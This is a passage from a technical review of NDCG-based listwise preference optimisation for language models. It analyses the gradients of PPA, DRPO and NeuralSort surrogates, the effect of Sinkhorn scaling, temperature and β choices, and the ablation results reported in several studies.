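PPA improves steadily with longer lists. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it consistently beats the other methods on lists of more than four, but SLiC and ListMLE both beat it on lists of six when ArmoRM is the judge. PPA's lead over all-pairs DPO doesn't grow with list length. It is 1.2 points with two responses, −0.4 with four, 1.0 with six and 0.4 with eight. The lead is largest with two responses, where there is only one pair to order, but it should be smallest there if it came from treating the list as a whole.

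Adding responses matters more than changing the loss. On Mistral, training DPO on all eight responses instead of only the best and worst raises its win rate from 71.9% to 85.3%, while switching from all-pairs DPO to PPA changes the win rate by less than half a percentage point. Comparing the best response with the other seven works almost as well as comparing all 28 pairs, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that the number of responses matters more than the number of comparisons. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, though, because training Mistral took about 12 hours on lists of eight and 3.5 hours on pairs.

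PPA did not noticeably increase training time. Sorting and scaling take 37 milliseconds per list, 50 times as long as the comparisons in DPO. But over the whole training set, this takes 37 minutes on one GPU by this report's calculation, and Mistral's training used sixteen GPUs.

The small differences between losses are less surprising given the first gradient step, when all scores are tied. All-pairs DPO pushes each response in proportion to the number of responses with lower labels minus the number with higher labels, so eight responses, from best to worst, get pushes proportional to 7, 5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5 and −7. SLiC gives the same proportions. PPA pushes each response in proportion to its gain minus the list's average gain. For a list of eight responses printed by Zhou and colleagues, with labels from 0.84 down to 0.19, the pushes from PPA and all-pairs DPO have a correlation of 0.98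 (derived here). The pushes should stay similar while the differences between scores are small relative to the temperature.

This also weakens one of the arguments for PPA. Zhao and colleagues argue that pairwise losses harm the model by treating good responses as negative examples whenever they lose to slightly better ones. That is true of the loss that compares the best response with the rest, which pushes the second-best response down, but all-pairs DPO pushes that response up because the response beats six others and loses to one.

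### Does NDCG training correct more misranked pairs?

Zhao and colleagues propose another reason to prefer NDCG. They count "successful rank flips", which are pairs where the reference model gives the worse response a higher probability but the trained model gives the better one a higher probability. Their plots show more successful flips for PPA than for DPO or LiPO-λ. They infer that PPA has higher ranking accuracy, but this count leaves out pairs that were ranked correctly before training and incorrectly after it.

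They also offer a proof that NDCG training should flip more pairs than DPO. Let $X$ be the log-probability of the better response minus that of the worse one under the reference model, and let $c$ be the change in this difference during training. Training flips a pair if $X < 0$ and $X + c > 0$. They assume that $X$ and $c$ are independent and normally distributed, and that $X$ has mean zero. They also assume that DPO, which rewards wide margins, produces changes with a large mean and spread. Because NDCG rewards only the right order, they assume its changes are small, consistent and positive at least as often as DPO's.

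That last assumption is most of what had to be proved, and the conclusion doesn't follow even if it is true. A flip requires the change to be larger than the reference model's error, and small changes rarely are. Suppose $X$ has a standard deviation of 1. If $c$ has a mean and standard deviation of 0.1, it is positive 84% of the time, but training flips only about 9% of the misranked pairs. If both are 1, $c$ is positive just as often, but training flips about 58% (calculated for this report). The assumptions therefore allow DPO to flip far more pairs. The error is in the last step of the algebra, which divides a negative quantity by the smaller standard deviation and treats the result as larger.

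The flips are also measured in raw probabilities, whereas PPA and DPO both order responses by reference-relative scores. The better response has the higher score whenever $c > 0$, so a model can reach a perfect NDCG without flipping any pair in the raw probabilities. PPA may still flip more pairs in practice, as the plots show, but the reason is unknown.

A simpler result in the same paper, that NDCG is highest when the model's order matches the labels, is correct, but it applies to the true metric rather than the surrogate. At a fixed temperature, the surrogate only approaches its maximum as correctly ordered scores move further apart, so PPA also keeps rewarding wider margins after the order is right.

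### Removing the Sinkhorn scaling

Zhao and colleagues changed one part of PPA at a time and retrained Qwen. In the table, $r$ is the rank.

| Version of PPA | Pair judge | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.25 | 61.36 |
| Label used as the gain | 63.49 | 61.28 |
| Discount $1/\sqrt{r}$ | 63.16 | 60.19 |
| Discount $1/r$ | 62.78 | 59.76 |
| Discount $1/r^2$ | 62.47 | 60.19 |
| NDCG@4 on lists of eight | 61.92 | 59.35 |
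| No Sinkhorn scaling | 57.32 | 56.20 |

The choice of gain could not have mattered much, because $2^\psi - 1$ stays close to $\psi$ for labels between 0 and 1. The discounts and the cut-off may have small effects. Without Sinkhorn scaling, PPA drops 6.9 points, more than four standard errors, and falls below every other loss in the main comparison, including DPO with only the best and worst responses.

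The damage can be worked out when the scores are close together compared with the temperature. Each softmax is then nearly linear, and the unscaled surrogate is approximately (derived here)

$$\text{constant} + \frac{1}{K\tau\,\text{IDCG}} \sum_{j=1}^{K} (G_j - \bar G)\,(a\,s_j - b\,d_j)$$

where $\bar G$ is the average gain and $d_j = \sum_k |s_j - s_k|$ is the total distance of response $j$'s score from the others. The constants are $a = \sum_i D(i)(K + 1 - 2i)$ and $b = \sum_i D(i)$, which are 6.75 and 3.95 for a list of eight.

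The term with $a$ does what a ranking loss should do, which is to reward high scores for good responses. The term with $b$ rewards good responses for staying near the others and bad responses for being far away, whether above or below. For the response with the highest score, the two terms together give a derivative proportional to

$$(a - 6b)(G - \bar G) = -17.0\,(G - \bar G)$$

This has the wrong sign. The gradient pulls the top response down if it is better than average and pushes it up if it is worse. Sinkhorn scaling removes the term with $b$, and the factor becomes +6.75.

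The problem lasts beyond the first few steps. In a correctly ordered list of eight with evenly spaced gains and scores, the unscaled loss lowers the best response's score as long as neighbouring scores are less than about $0.7\tau$ apart (calculated for this report). With $\tau = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the values used for Qwen, the log-probability ratios of neighbouring responses would have to differ by about 7, and those of the best and worst by about 49, before this stopped. At the bottom of the list, the term with $b$ correctly strengthens the downward push on a bad response, so the model can still learn what to avoid. This is consistent with the 57% win rate, which is above one half but lower than any other.

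### A NeuralSort loss near the bottom

Zhou and colleagues compared relaxations while developing DRPO, which also replaces the reference-relative score with a new one. They used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected response. They added six responses from a fine-tuned Qwen1.5-4B model to make lists of eight, and used a reward model based on DeBERTa to produce the labels. They trained Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters.

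Their win rates measure how often a judge (GPT-4 or the DeBERTa reward model) prefers the trained model's response to the dataset's preferred one, so they are not comparable with PPA's.

| Loss | 0.5B, GPT-4 | 0.5B, reward model | 1.8B, GPT-4 | 1.8B, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.27 | 29.49 | 37.43 | 30.66 |
| DPO | 28.26 | 34.96 | 47.60 | 57.62 |
| DPO, all pairs | 33.90 | 45.70 | 56.15 | 66.99 |
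| LiPO-λ | 35.59 | 53.71 | 62.95 | 73.63 |
| Neural Sort | 26.40 | 35.35 | 39.94 | 42.77 |
| PiRank | 26.08 | 38.87 | 50.71 | 56.64 |
| Fast Soft Sort | 37.58 | 51.95 | 61.90 | 71.87 |
| Sorting network, cross-entropy | 28.97 | 44.53 | 49.39 | 64.06 |
| Sorting network, diffNDCG | 38.30 | 53.91 | not given | not given |
| DRPO | 42.80 | 58.40 | 69.08 | 82.61 |

The rows differ in more than the relaxation. Zhou and colleagues label one row as a differentiable sorting network, but its figures are identical to those for DRPO without the NDCG loss and the new score, so that row uses cross-entropy with the correct permutation. They don't describe the loss used for the Neural Sort or Fast Soft Sort rows. PiRank is the only NeuralSort row that was clearly trained with an NDCG surrogate, assuming they implemented it in its original form. DRPO's row benefits from a different score, so the row to compare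 with PiRank is diffNDCG with reference-relative scores.

That comparison favours the sorting network by 12 points with GPT-4 as judge and 15 with the reward model. Both gaps are several times larger than the uncertainties of 1.5 to 3.4 points that Zhou and colleagues report for the figures. On the smaller model, PiRank is slightly behind DPO with GPT-4 as judge and slightly ahead with the reward model. On the larger model, it is ahead with GPT-4 and behind with the reward model.

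This pattern resembles the result of removing Sinkhorn scaling from PPA. In both studies, a NeuralSort loss without column scaling performs roughly the same as or worse than DPO with one pair per prompt, and clearly worse than DPO with all pairs. Losses that use the whole list without the column problem do much better. Sorting networks avoid the problem because their column sums are correct by construction, and Fast Soft Sort avoids it because it has no matrix.

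Zhou and colleagues present the results as a case for sorting networks, although PPA suggests that column scaling would also have helped. Nobody seems to have run the test that would decide the matter, which is PiRank with Sinkhorn scaling on the HH data. Several other settings also differ between the studies:

| Setting | PPA | PiRank in the DRPO study |
|---|---|---|
| Column scaling | 50 rounds | not reported, and absent from the original PiRank |
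| Temperature $\tau$ | 1 | not reported |
| Multiplier $\beta$ | 0.1 for Qwen, 0.05 for Mistral | not reported, but 0.1 for DPO and LiPO-λ |
| Labels | ArmoRM scores | average probability of winning, from DeBERTa |
| Responses | UltraFeedback and Llama3-8B | HH and Qwen1.5-4B |
| Optimiser and batch size | AdamW, 128 | RMSprop, 4 |

The most serious omission is the temperature. If Zhou and colleagues ran PiRank at a temperature far below the differences between scores, the column sums would have been close to one and scaling would have changed little. Weak gradients would then be a better explanation for the poor result. Changing only the score, from the reference-relative one to DRPO's, raises PiRank from 26.08% to 42.35% on the smaller model, almost level with DRPO. NeuralSort without scaling can therefore work well when the scores suit the temperature, and PiRank's low figure is weak evidence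 about NeuralSort in general.

### Weighting pairs instead of smoothing the sort

LiPO-λ, which uses NDCG only to weight pairs, is the natural alternative to a surrogate. It has no sorting temperature, and a badly misordered pair keeps a strong gradient. But its weights depend on exact ranks, so they jump whenever two responses change places. At the start of training, when all scores are tied, the weights depend on how the code breaks ties. If the code puts the best two responses last instead of first, the weight on that pair is about a twentieth as large (calculated for this report). This effect is probably brief because the scores separate after the first update.

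Liu and colleagues report that LiPO-λ beats versions of DPO and SLiC "by a clear margin" on several tasks. Later studies only partly support this. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, LiPO-λ beats all-pairs DPO by between 2 and 8 points with both judges and both model sizes. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, LiPO-λ trails all-pairs DPO by up to 1.5 points on all three models with the pair judge, but leads by up to 3.3 points for all three on AlpacaEval.

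LiPO-λ is competitive with the NDCG surrogates. On the HH data with reference-relative scores, diffNDCG and LiPO-λ have almost the same win rate when the reward model is the judge, 53.9% and 53.7%. With GPT-4 as judge, they differ by 2.7 points, which is less than the stated uncertainty of either figure. DRPO clearly beats LiPO-λ only when DRPO also uses its own score. PPA's wins over LiPO-λ in direct comparisons are the best evidence that smoothing the sort helps, but they may come from a single training run.

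### Other language-model work

Few other methods have followed PPA and DRPO in using differentiable NDCG surrogates for preference optimisation. *In-context Ranking Preference Optimization* (2025), which deals with models that write out a ranked list, names them as the two methods that do so. More recent work has also used weighted pairs. CRPO, a multilingual training method from *Language Chain in Alignment*, builds on LambdaLoss, the framework behind LiPO-λ's weights. It consistently outperformed standard approaches in five languages, and the gains persisted under several weighting schemes.

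Neither SoftSort nor the optimal transport method of Cuturi and colleagues appears to have been used as an NDCG surrogate in published work on preference optimisation of language models. Fast Soft Sort appears only as a baseline in the DRPO study. It came second to DRPO among the losses in the main comparison on the smaller model, with GPT-4 as judge. That makes it the most promising of the less-tested relaxations, but the result is hard to build on because the study states neither the loss nor the temperature used.

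## Temperature: accuracy against usable gradients

All of these surrogates need a temperature, and researchers have used values from about 0.003 to 1,000. A low temperature keeps the surrogate close to NDCG, including its flat steps. A high temperature gives a smoother slope but approximates NDCG less accurately.

### One pair of responses

Suppose the better of two responses leads by a score gap $d$. The exact comparison between them is 1, and the soft comparison is $\sigma(d/\tau)$, both in ApproxNDCG and in a NeuralSort matrix for two responses. The error is

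$$1 - \sigma(d/\tau) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{d/\tau}} \approx e^{-d/\tau}$$

where the approximation holds once $d$ is a few times $\tau$. The gradient, meaning the rate at which the soft comparison changes with the gap, is

$$\frac{\sigma'(d/\tau)}{\tau}, \qquad \sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)\,(1 - \sigma(z))$$

The gradient is $1/(4\tau)$ at a tie. Because the error is one of its factors, the gradient shrinks like $e^{-d/\tau}/\tau$ for wide gaps. At a given temperature, training therefore has the least effect on the pairs that the surrogate represents most accurately.

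The table gives figures calculated here for $d = 1$. The NDCG bias is for a surrogate built on a soft permutation matrix, with labels of 1 and 0.

| τ | Error in the comparison | NDCG bias | Gradient at d = 1 | Gradient at a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | −0.00002 | 0.0005 | 2.5 |
| 0.65 | 0.18 | −0.065 | 0.224 | 0.385 |
| 10 | 0.48 | −0.175 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

If the worse response leads by the same gap, the gradient is the same and the bias has the opposite sign.

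The middle row gives the largest gradient. With $z = d/\tau$, setting the derivative of the gradient with respect to $\tau$ to zero gives $z \tanh(z/2) = 1$, so $z \approx 1.54$ and $\tau \approx 0.65d$ (derived here). A single temperature therefore cannot maximise the gradient for pairs with different gaps, and a list of eight responses has 28 pairs.

The peak is broad, though. A pair has at least half of its best possible gradient at any temperature between $0.30d$ and $2.1d$, so one temperature works reasonably well for gaps between about $0.47\tau$ and $3.3\tau$, a sevenfold range. Eight evenly spaced scores have gaps of one to seven spacings, which a temperature of 2.1 spacings just covers (calculated for this report). Bruch and colleagues found no significant difference between steepness values of 5 and 40, a similarly wide range. Real lists can be much less even, with two responses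 almost tied and a third far behind.

### Three ways for a temperature to fail

At any temperature, the soft comparison rises from 0 to 1 as a pair goes from badly misordered to clearly correct. Lowering the temperature confines this rise to a narrower band of gaps. The gradient is at least half its peak only within $1.76\tau$ of a tie, and the surrogate soon becomes flat beyond that. A misordered pair in the flat region stays misordered unless other responses or prompts move it.

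Inside the band, the gradient peaks sharply. Suppose the score gaps in a dataset are spread evenly from $-L$ to $L$, with $L$ much larger than $\tau$. The average gradient is then $1/(2L)$ at any temperature, but the average squared gradient is $1/(12L\tau)$ (derived here). Halving the temperature doubles the average squared gradient without changing the average gradient, so the gradient becomes noisier. At $\tau = 0.01L$, it is as noisy as if only 3% of the pairs contributed to it. The appendix of *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations* reports that higher temperatures also gave gradient estimates with lower variance on the image-sorting test.

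At high temperatures the surrogate is inaccurate and nearly flat. Paulus and colleagues show that softly sorted values converge to the mean of the list as the temperature rises. Every rank then has the average gain, so the order barely affects the surrogate. The small size of the gradient is easy to fix, because Adam and AdamW, the optimisers used for PiRank and PPA, divide each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Multiplying a loss by a constant therefore hardly changes the updates.

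The direction of the gradient is harder to fix. At a very high temperature, PPA's gradient acts as if all the scores in a list were tied, and pushes each response's score in proportion to its gain minus the list's average gain. Training then no longer concentrates on mistakes, and it keeps raising the score of a good response that already ranks first. The discounts affect only the overall size of the gradient, so the emphasis on the top rank disappears too (derived here). Training on such a loss could still produce a useful model, but its usefulness would have little to do with NDCG.

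One test list in Zhao and colleagues shows all three problems. Its five responses have labels 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The last four have scores equal to their labels, and the score $x$ of the best response varies. The table gives the bias of PPA's surrogate at $x = 1$, where the order is correct (calculated for this report, using the scores as printed).

| τ | NDCG surrogate | Bias |
|---|---|---|
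| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.992 | −0.008 |
| 1 | 0.929 | −0.071 |
| 10 | 0.849 | −0.151 |

At $\tau = 0.01$, the slope with respect to $x$ is 1.24 where the best response ties with the second-best, at $x = 0.8$. At $x = 0.7$ it is only about 0.0004. At $\tau = 10$, it is about 0.013 throughout. Zhao and colleagues' own plots of the gradient have the same shapes, with sharp spikes at low temperatures and an almost flat curve at $\tau = 10$. (Their text also describes ApproxNDCG as spiky at low $\alpha$, but its formula gives spikes at high $\alpha$.)

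### What DPO does with a badly misranked pair

DPO uses the same sigmoid as these surrogates but takes its logarithm. For a pair with $z = s_w - s_l$ and $\tau = 1$, the soft comparison is $\sigma(z)$ and DPO maximises $\log \sigma(z)$. The gradients are

$$\frac{d}{dz}\,\sigma(z) = \sigma(z)\,(1 - \sigma(z)), \qquad \frac{d}{dz}\log \sigma(z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$$

DPO's gradient is thus the surrogate's gradient divided by $\sigma(z)$, which is close to zero when the order is badly wrong (values worked here).

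| Lead of the better response, z | Soft comparison's gradient | DPO's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| −3 | 0.045 | 0.953 |
| −1 | 0.197 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

When a pair is in the right order by a comfortable margin, the DPO and surrogate gradients are almost identical, and both shrink at the same rate as the margin grows. They differ on misranked pairs, where DPO's gradient is largest for the worst mistakes and the surrogate's is close to zero for them.

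If a model scores one response far above another and the label disagrees, the label may be wrong. The surrogate's gradient on such a pair approaches zero as the gap widens, which limits the effect of a wrong label, while DPO's approaches 1. But early in training, a large error is more likely to come from the model, and the surrogate then provides almost no gradient on the most informative pairs.

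*Optimize What You Evaluate With* (2020), a study of search ranking, makes a similar criticism of losses built on the ordinary sigmoid. Their gradient is a symmetric bell curve, so a pair ranked wrongly by some margin gets the same gradient as a pair ranked correctly by that margin. The paper reports better results when the loss takes account of which document should rank higher. Even so, ApproxNDCG reached the highest NDCG of the neural baselines in its tests, ahead of ListNet and ListMLE.

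### PPA did worse when its surrogate was more accurate

Zhao and colleagues trained models at several temperatures and compared win rates with the accuracy of the surrogate. Win rates tended to fall as the surrogate came closer to the true NDCG. The best temperature was 1, which gives a visible bias in the five-response example. Very high temperatures also gave poor results, which they attribute to the flat gradient and large error. They report that ApproxNDCG works best only once its accuracy passes a certain threshold.

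The paper shows the win rates for different temperatures only in a plot, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Small differences between temperatures could be noise, like the 1.6-point gap between the paper's RankNet and all-pairs DPO results. The paper does give numerical results for different values of $\beta$, which has the same effect on the surrogate as $1/\tau$.

Zhao and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that an accurate surrogate has the same plateaus as NDCG, where the gradient is zero and the model can't learn. Plateaus can't be a problem at the start of training, because all the scores are tied and every pair is at the peak of its gradient. They also do no harm to pairs already in the right order. If plateaus are the cause, low temperatures should leave more pairs stuck in the wrong order and lower the true NDCG on the training lists. Zhao and colleagues don't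 report that NDCG for each temperature, although it would be easy to compute.

The other explanation is that many lists contain several good responses with similar labels, and forcing them into a strict order can make some of them less likely. Responses with similar gains tend to end up with similar scores, and a low temperature concentrates the gradient on pairs with similar scores. It can therefore force an order on these responses even though a small difference in gain means a small step in NDCG at any temperature.

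Suppose a model's scores have come to equal the gains, which differ by 0.05 in one pair of responses and by 0.5 in another. Ignoring the discounts, the gradient on each pair is its gain difference times the slope of the sigmoid. The nearly equal pair gets about a tenth as much gradient as the other at $\tau = 1$, but 3.5 times as much at $\tau = 0.1$ (calculated for this report). At the lower temperature, training therefore works mainly on nearly equal pairs, whose order the reward model may have got wrong.

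Lowering the temperature can even cause a good response's score to be pushed down instead of up. In an example worked out for this report, three responses have gains of 1, 0.95 and 0. At a high temperature, the pushes on their scores are proportional to 0.35, 0.30 and −0.65, so both good responses rise. At a low temperature, if the top two scores are close and the third is far behind, only the top two responses have a gradient, which pushes the best up and the second-best down. This supports the second explanation, though it doesn't show that the effect is large enough to account for the win rates. Rounding the labels so that similar responses get equal gains would test the explanation. If nearly equal labels are the problem, low temperatures should then do much less harm.

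A third possible explanation, which Zhao and colleagues don't raise, is that low temperatures stop training sooner. A pair's gradient falls to 1% of its peak once the score gap reaches about $6\tau$, which is 0.6 at $\tau = 0.1$ and 6 at $\tau = 1$. A model trained at the lower temperature may therefore stay closer to the starting model, and the win rate measures improvement over that model. Comparing how far each model moved from the starting model would help distinguish this explanation from the other two.

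### Temperatures in search ranking

Studies of search ranking also favour a moderate amount of smoothing, but their temperatures are hard to compare because the same NeuralSort temperature blurs a short list more than a long one when the scores cover the same range. To correct for this, the last column of the table gives the equivalent optimal transport temperature for each $\tau$, calculated for this report.

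| Experiment | List length | τ | τ/(K − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralNDCG, search data | 240 | 1 | 0.004 |
| PiRank, smaller experiments | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| PPA, language models | 8 | 1 | 0.14 |
| PiRank, main experiments | 200 | 1,000 | 5 |

Even after the correction, the largest value is 1,200 times the smallest. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the scale of the scores. NeuralNDCG used a tanh to limit its scores, while Swezey and colleagues report no such limit for PiRank. Their smaller and main experiments also used different networks and training settings. *Optimize What You Evaluate With* recommends carefully checking the activation function in a ranking network's last layer. That function controls the size of the gaps between scores. Language models have no such layer to choose, but $\beta$ plays a similar role.

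How accurate a soft sort is at a given temperature depends on the scale of the scores. Zhao and colleagues softly sort the numbers 9, 5, 2 and 1 with NeuralSort at $\tau = 1$ and get 8.93, 4.94, 1.86 and 1.26, which is close to the exact sort. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski use the same temperature to sort six relevance labels by scores between 0.01 and 0.65, and the top label drops from 4 to 3.39 while the bottom one rises from 0 to 1.28.

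They chose a temperature of 1 for NeuralNDCG and ApproxNDCG after trying values from 0.01 to 100, but don't report how much worse the other values performed.

Swezey and colleagues trained PiRank on Web30K with lists of 100 at temperatures of 0.1, 1, 5 and 10. Temperatures above 1 sped up training, especially at the start. Low temperatures produced large gradients, and the loss stalled or even diverged. This fits the spikes in the one-pair calculation better than the plateaus, which alone would only slow training. The surrogate still followed the true NDCG@10 closely on the validation data. But these values are averages over many queries and can match even when those for individual lists don't, so smoothing can be quite strong before it shows up in a plot of the averages.

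### Annealing and heavier tails

Annealing is a compromise that starts training at a high temperature, where gradients are smooth, and gradually lowers it so that the surrogate ends up close to NDCG. Swezey and colleagues tried an exponentially decreasing temperature and a fixed temperature of $10^{12}$. They plot both runs without giving final scores, and they used a fixed temperature for their main results. The run at $10^{12}$ is a poor test of smoothing in general because its gradients would be far smaller than the constant that Adam adds to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the updates would shrink too.

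The case for annealing is weaker for language models. Reference-relative scores start tied and spread out during training, so at a fixed temperature the ratio of score gap to temperature, $d/\tau$, rises and the surrogate sharpens without any schedule. Lowering the temperature would sharpen it further. To keep the gradient for a typical pair near its maximum, the temperature would have to rise with the gap, staying at about 0.65 times its size.

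Another approach is to change the loss during training. *Large-scale Stochastic Optimization of NDCG Surrogates for Deep Learning with Provable Convergence* recommends an initial warm-up on a simpler ranking loss. For a language model, the natural equivalent would be to start with DPO, which corrects badly misranked pairs, and switch to an NDCG surrogate once most gaps are small or in the right direction.

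Changing the shape of the soft comparison could help even more. The transformation that Petersen and colleagues apply in their sorting networks moves score gaps closer to −1 and +1, which keeps pairs away from both the spike at zero and the flat regions further out. The inverse-square function in DRPO's network helps with wide gaps. If the temperature is ten times too low for a given pair, an ordinary sigmoid has about 0.001% of the gradient it would have at its best temperature, while the inverse-square function still has 20% (derived here). The inverse-square function is less accurate, with an error of 0.03 for a gap of $10\tau$, compared with 0.00005 for the sigmoid. This difference matters little if closer approximation doesn't improve the trained model.

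Sorting networks have another reason to avoid the ordinary sigmoid. They compute a soft minimum and maximum of each pair of scores and pass the results to the next layer. With a sigmoid, the soft minimum of $a$ and $b$ is

$$a\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{b - a}{\tau}\right) + b\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{a - b}{\tau}\right)$$

If $a$ is more than about $1.28\tau$ above $b$, raising it further lowers this soft minimum, so the gradient has the wrong sign (derived here). *Monotonic Differentiable Sorting Networks* (2022) presents networks whose sorted outputs never fall when an input rises. The problem is less direct for NDCG, because the gains stay fixed and the scores only determine how the network mixes them. But in any network with several layers, later comparisons use softly sorted scores, so a wrong sign in one layer can affect the next.

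### Ranking correctly when labels are noisy

So far the labels have been treated as fixed. People often disagree about a response, however, so the labels for a list can vary from one judge to another. Let $\mu_j$ be the average over judges of the normalised gain:

$$\mu_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{G_j}{\text{IDCG}}\right]$$

For a fixed order, the expected NDCG is $\sum_j \mu_j D(r_j)$, so sorting the responses by decreasing $\mu_j$ maximises it. Theorists call a surrogate consistent, or calibrated, if optimising its expected value also optimises the expected NDCG for every label distribution.

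*Online Learning to Rank with Top-k Feedback* (2016) restates a condition from Ravikumar and colleagues that the scores minimising the expected loss must be an invertible, order-preserving function of the values $\mu_j$. The condition covers both convex and non-convex losses. *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (2012) also finds that preserving order is both necessary and sufficient. The simplest loss that meets the condition is the squared difference between each score and its normalised gain, because the expected squared error is lowest at the mean. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* notes that under a slightly stronger definition of consistency, every consistent surrogate must be a Bregman distance, a family of losses that includes the squared error.

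Sorting by $\mu_j$ can give surprising results. Suppose 55% of judges give responses A and B gains of 1 and 0.5, and the other 45% give them gains of 0 and 0.4. A wins more often and has the higher average gain, 0.55 against 0.455. But NDCG divides by a much smaller ideal DCG for the second group, so B's small gain there counts for more. The expected NDCG is 0.92 with B first and 0.83 with A first (worked here).

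DPO trained on these judgements would put A first, because it uses only the order of the labels. All-pairs DPO is therefore not consistent with NDCG. That is arguably an advantage here, since it is hard to see why a developer would prefer B. *NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence* (2025) proves that a squared-form loss is consistent with DCG, which is NDCG without the division by the ideal DCG. Under DCG, A should come first, so consistency with DCG does not guarantee consistency with NDCG, despite the paper's title.

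ApproxNDCG and fully scaled NeuralNDCG are both consistent at any fixed temperature, meaning that scores which bring the expected surrogate close enough to its upper limit must be in the best order. Both surrogates are linear in the normalised gains, so averaging over judges replaces each normalised gain with $\mu_j$. The upper limit is the best expected NDCG, and the expected surrogate approaches it only when the scores are in the best order and far apart compared with $\tau$ (derived here). The argument fails for PiRank, because an unscaled NeuralSort matrix can push the surrogate above 1 at a finite score gap.

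Consistency concerns the global optimum and does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach it. ApproxNDCG is consistent, but it can still settle into a wrong order when the sigmoid is steep. A loss that is convex in the scores has no suboptimal points where gradient descent on the scores can get stuck. *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (2014) notes that convex calibrated surrogates for NDCG exist and need only one score per item, and *A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates* (2019) derives a family of them from a general method.

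The squared error could be adapted to language models by subtracting the list's average from both the scores and the normalised gains. This is necessary because reference-relative scores leave out the unknown constant $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it doesn't change the order of the scores or the gains (derived here). The loss would need no temperature and would keep correcting badly misranked responses. However, it would be convex only in the scores, not in the model's parameters, because the scores are not a simple function of those parameters.

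The theory is less useful when the labels come from a reward model, as in PPA and DRPO. A fixed reward model always gives a response the same label, so sorting by $\mu_j$ is the same as sorting by label, and all-pairs DPO has the same ideal order as the NDCG surrogates. Because the reward model's errors are systematic, even a consistent loss would teach the language model to reproduce them.

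## How the scale of log-probability scores changes the temperature

A temperature of 1 is high for scores that differ by 0.1 and low for scores that differ by 100. With reference-relative scores, the multiplier $\beta$ scales those differences, so choosing $\beta$ also determines how smooth the surrogate is at a given temperature.

### Two settings that act as one

Write $\ell_j$ for the log of response $j$'s probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, so that $s_j = \beta \ell_j$. The surrogates covered so far depend on the scores only through $s/\tau$. This is plain for ApproxNDCG and SoftSort, whose formulas contain only score differences divided by $\tau$. NeuralSort's logits combine multiples of the scores with the distances between them, and both double when the scores double. Sinkhorn scaling uses only the finished matrix. Each layer of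 a sorting network passes on weighted averages of the scores, which double too. (The exception is the transport method of Cuturi and colleagues, when it standardises the scores first.) For any two responses,

$$\frac{s_i - s_j}{\tau} = \frac{\ell_i - \ell_j}{\tau/\beta}$$

The ratio $\tau/\beta$ is the effective temperature, measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A gap of one nat between two responses means that training has raised the probability of one relative to the other by a factor of about 2.7.

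Two runs with the same ratio $\beta/\tau$ have the same loss and the same gradient for every parameter, so tuning $\beta$ and $\tau$ separately wastes compute. A grid with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and $\tau$ at 0.1, 1 and 10 has nine runs but only five different losses, because the ratio takes only the values 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10.

Zhao and colleagues note this for ApproxNDCG. With $R_{ji} = e^{\ell_j - \ell_i}$, they rewrite the soft rank as

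$$\hat r_j = 1 + \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{1}{1 + R_{ji}^{\,\alpha\beta}}$$

which contains the steepness and the multiplier only as a product. (The 2024 version multiplies the ratio by $e^{\alpha\beta}$ instead of raising it to the power $\alpha\beta$.) For PPA, however, they present the scale of the scores and the temperature as two separate ablations, although both vary the same ratio.

They also describe $\beta$ as controlling how far the model deviates from the reference model. In DPO, this role is clearest when judges disagree. If 73% of them prefer one response, the expected loss is lowest at a score gap of 1, which corresponds to $1/\beta$ nats before scaling by $\beta$. When a reward model supplies fixed labels, no finite gap minimises the loss in either DPO or an NDCG surrogate, and $\beta$ limits the deviation only by determining how soon the gradient fades.

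### PPA's β sweep is a temperature sweep

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B with each loss at four values of $\beta$, keeping $\tau = 1$ for PPA. The table gives pair-judge win rates against the starting model.

| Loss | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA (effective temperature) | 59.58 (100) | 63.92 (20) | 64.25 (10) | 58.41 (2) |
| DPO, all pairs | 61.18 | 62.12 | 63.82 | 56.12 |
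| DPO, best against the rest | 56.13 | 59.86 | 60.32 | 54.24 |
| DPO, best and worst | 55.59 | 57.24 | 60.75 | 58.97 |
| SLiC | 59.30 | 63.31 | 62.68 | 55.23 |
| LiPO-λ | 54.52 | 60.77 | 62.30 | 57.72 |
| ListMLE | 57.49 | 61.81 | 63.03 | 56.05 |

PPA does best at 10 nats, but 20 nats is only 0.33 points behind, or about six of the 1,968 prompts. The sweep also gives numbers for some points on the paper's plot of win rates at different temperatures, because training at $\beta = 0.01$ and $\tau = 1$ is the same as training at $\beta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 10$. Likewise, $\beta = 0.5$ corresponds to $\tau = 0.2$.

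The sweep is weak evidence that an accurate surrogate lowers the win rate, because losses that don't approximate a sort drop by more over the same range of $\beta$. PPA's win rate drops by 5.8 points between 10 and 2 nats, where its surrogate becomes more accurate, and Zhao and colleagues attribute drops of this kind to the flat steps of NDCG. All-pairs DPO, however, drops by 7.7 points, and SLiC and ListMLE drop by about 7.

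Low temperatures may stop training too soon. This would explain every row, because a large $\beta$ has the same effect on all these losses. At a small $\beta$ the gradient hardly fades, and the model keeps changing after the changes stop helping. If this is right, a higher learning rate should recover some of the lost performance at $\beta = 0.5$, but all the runs used the same learning rate, so they don't test this.

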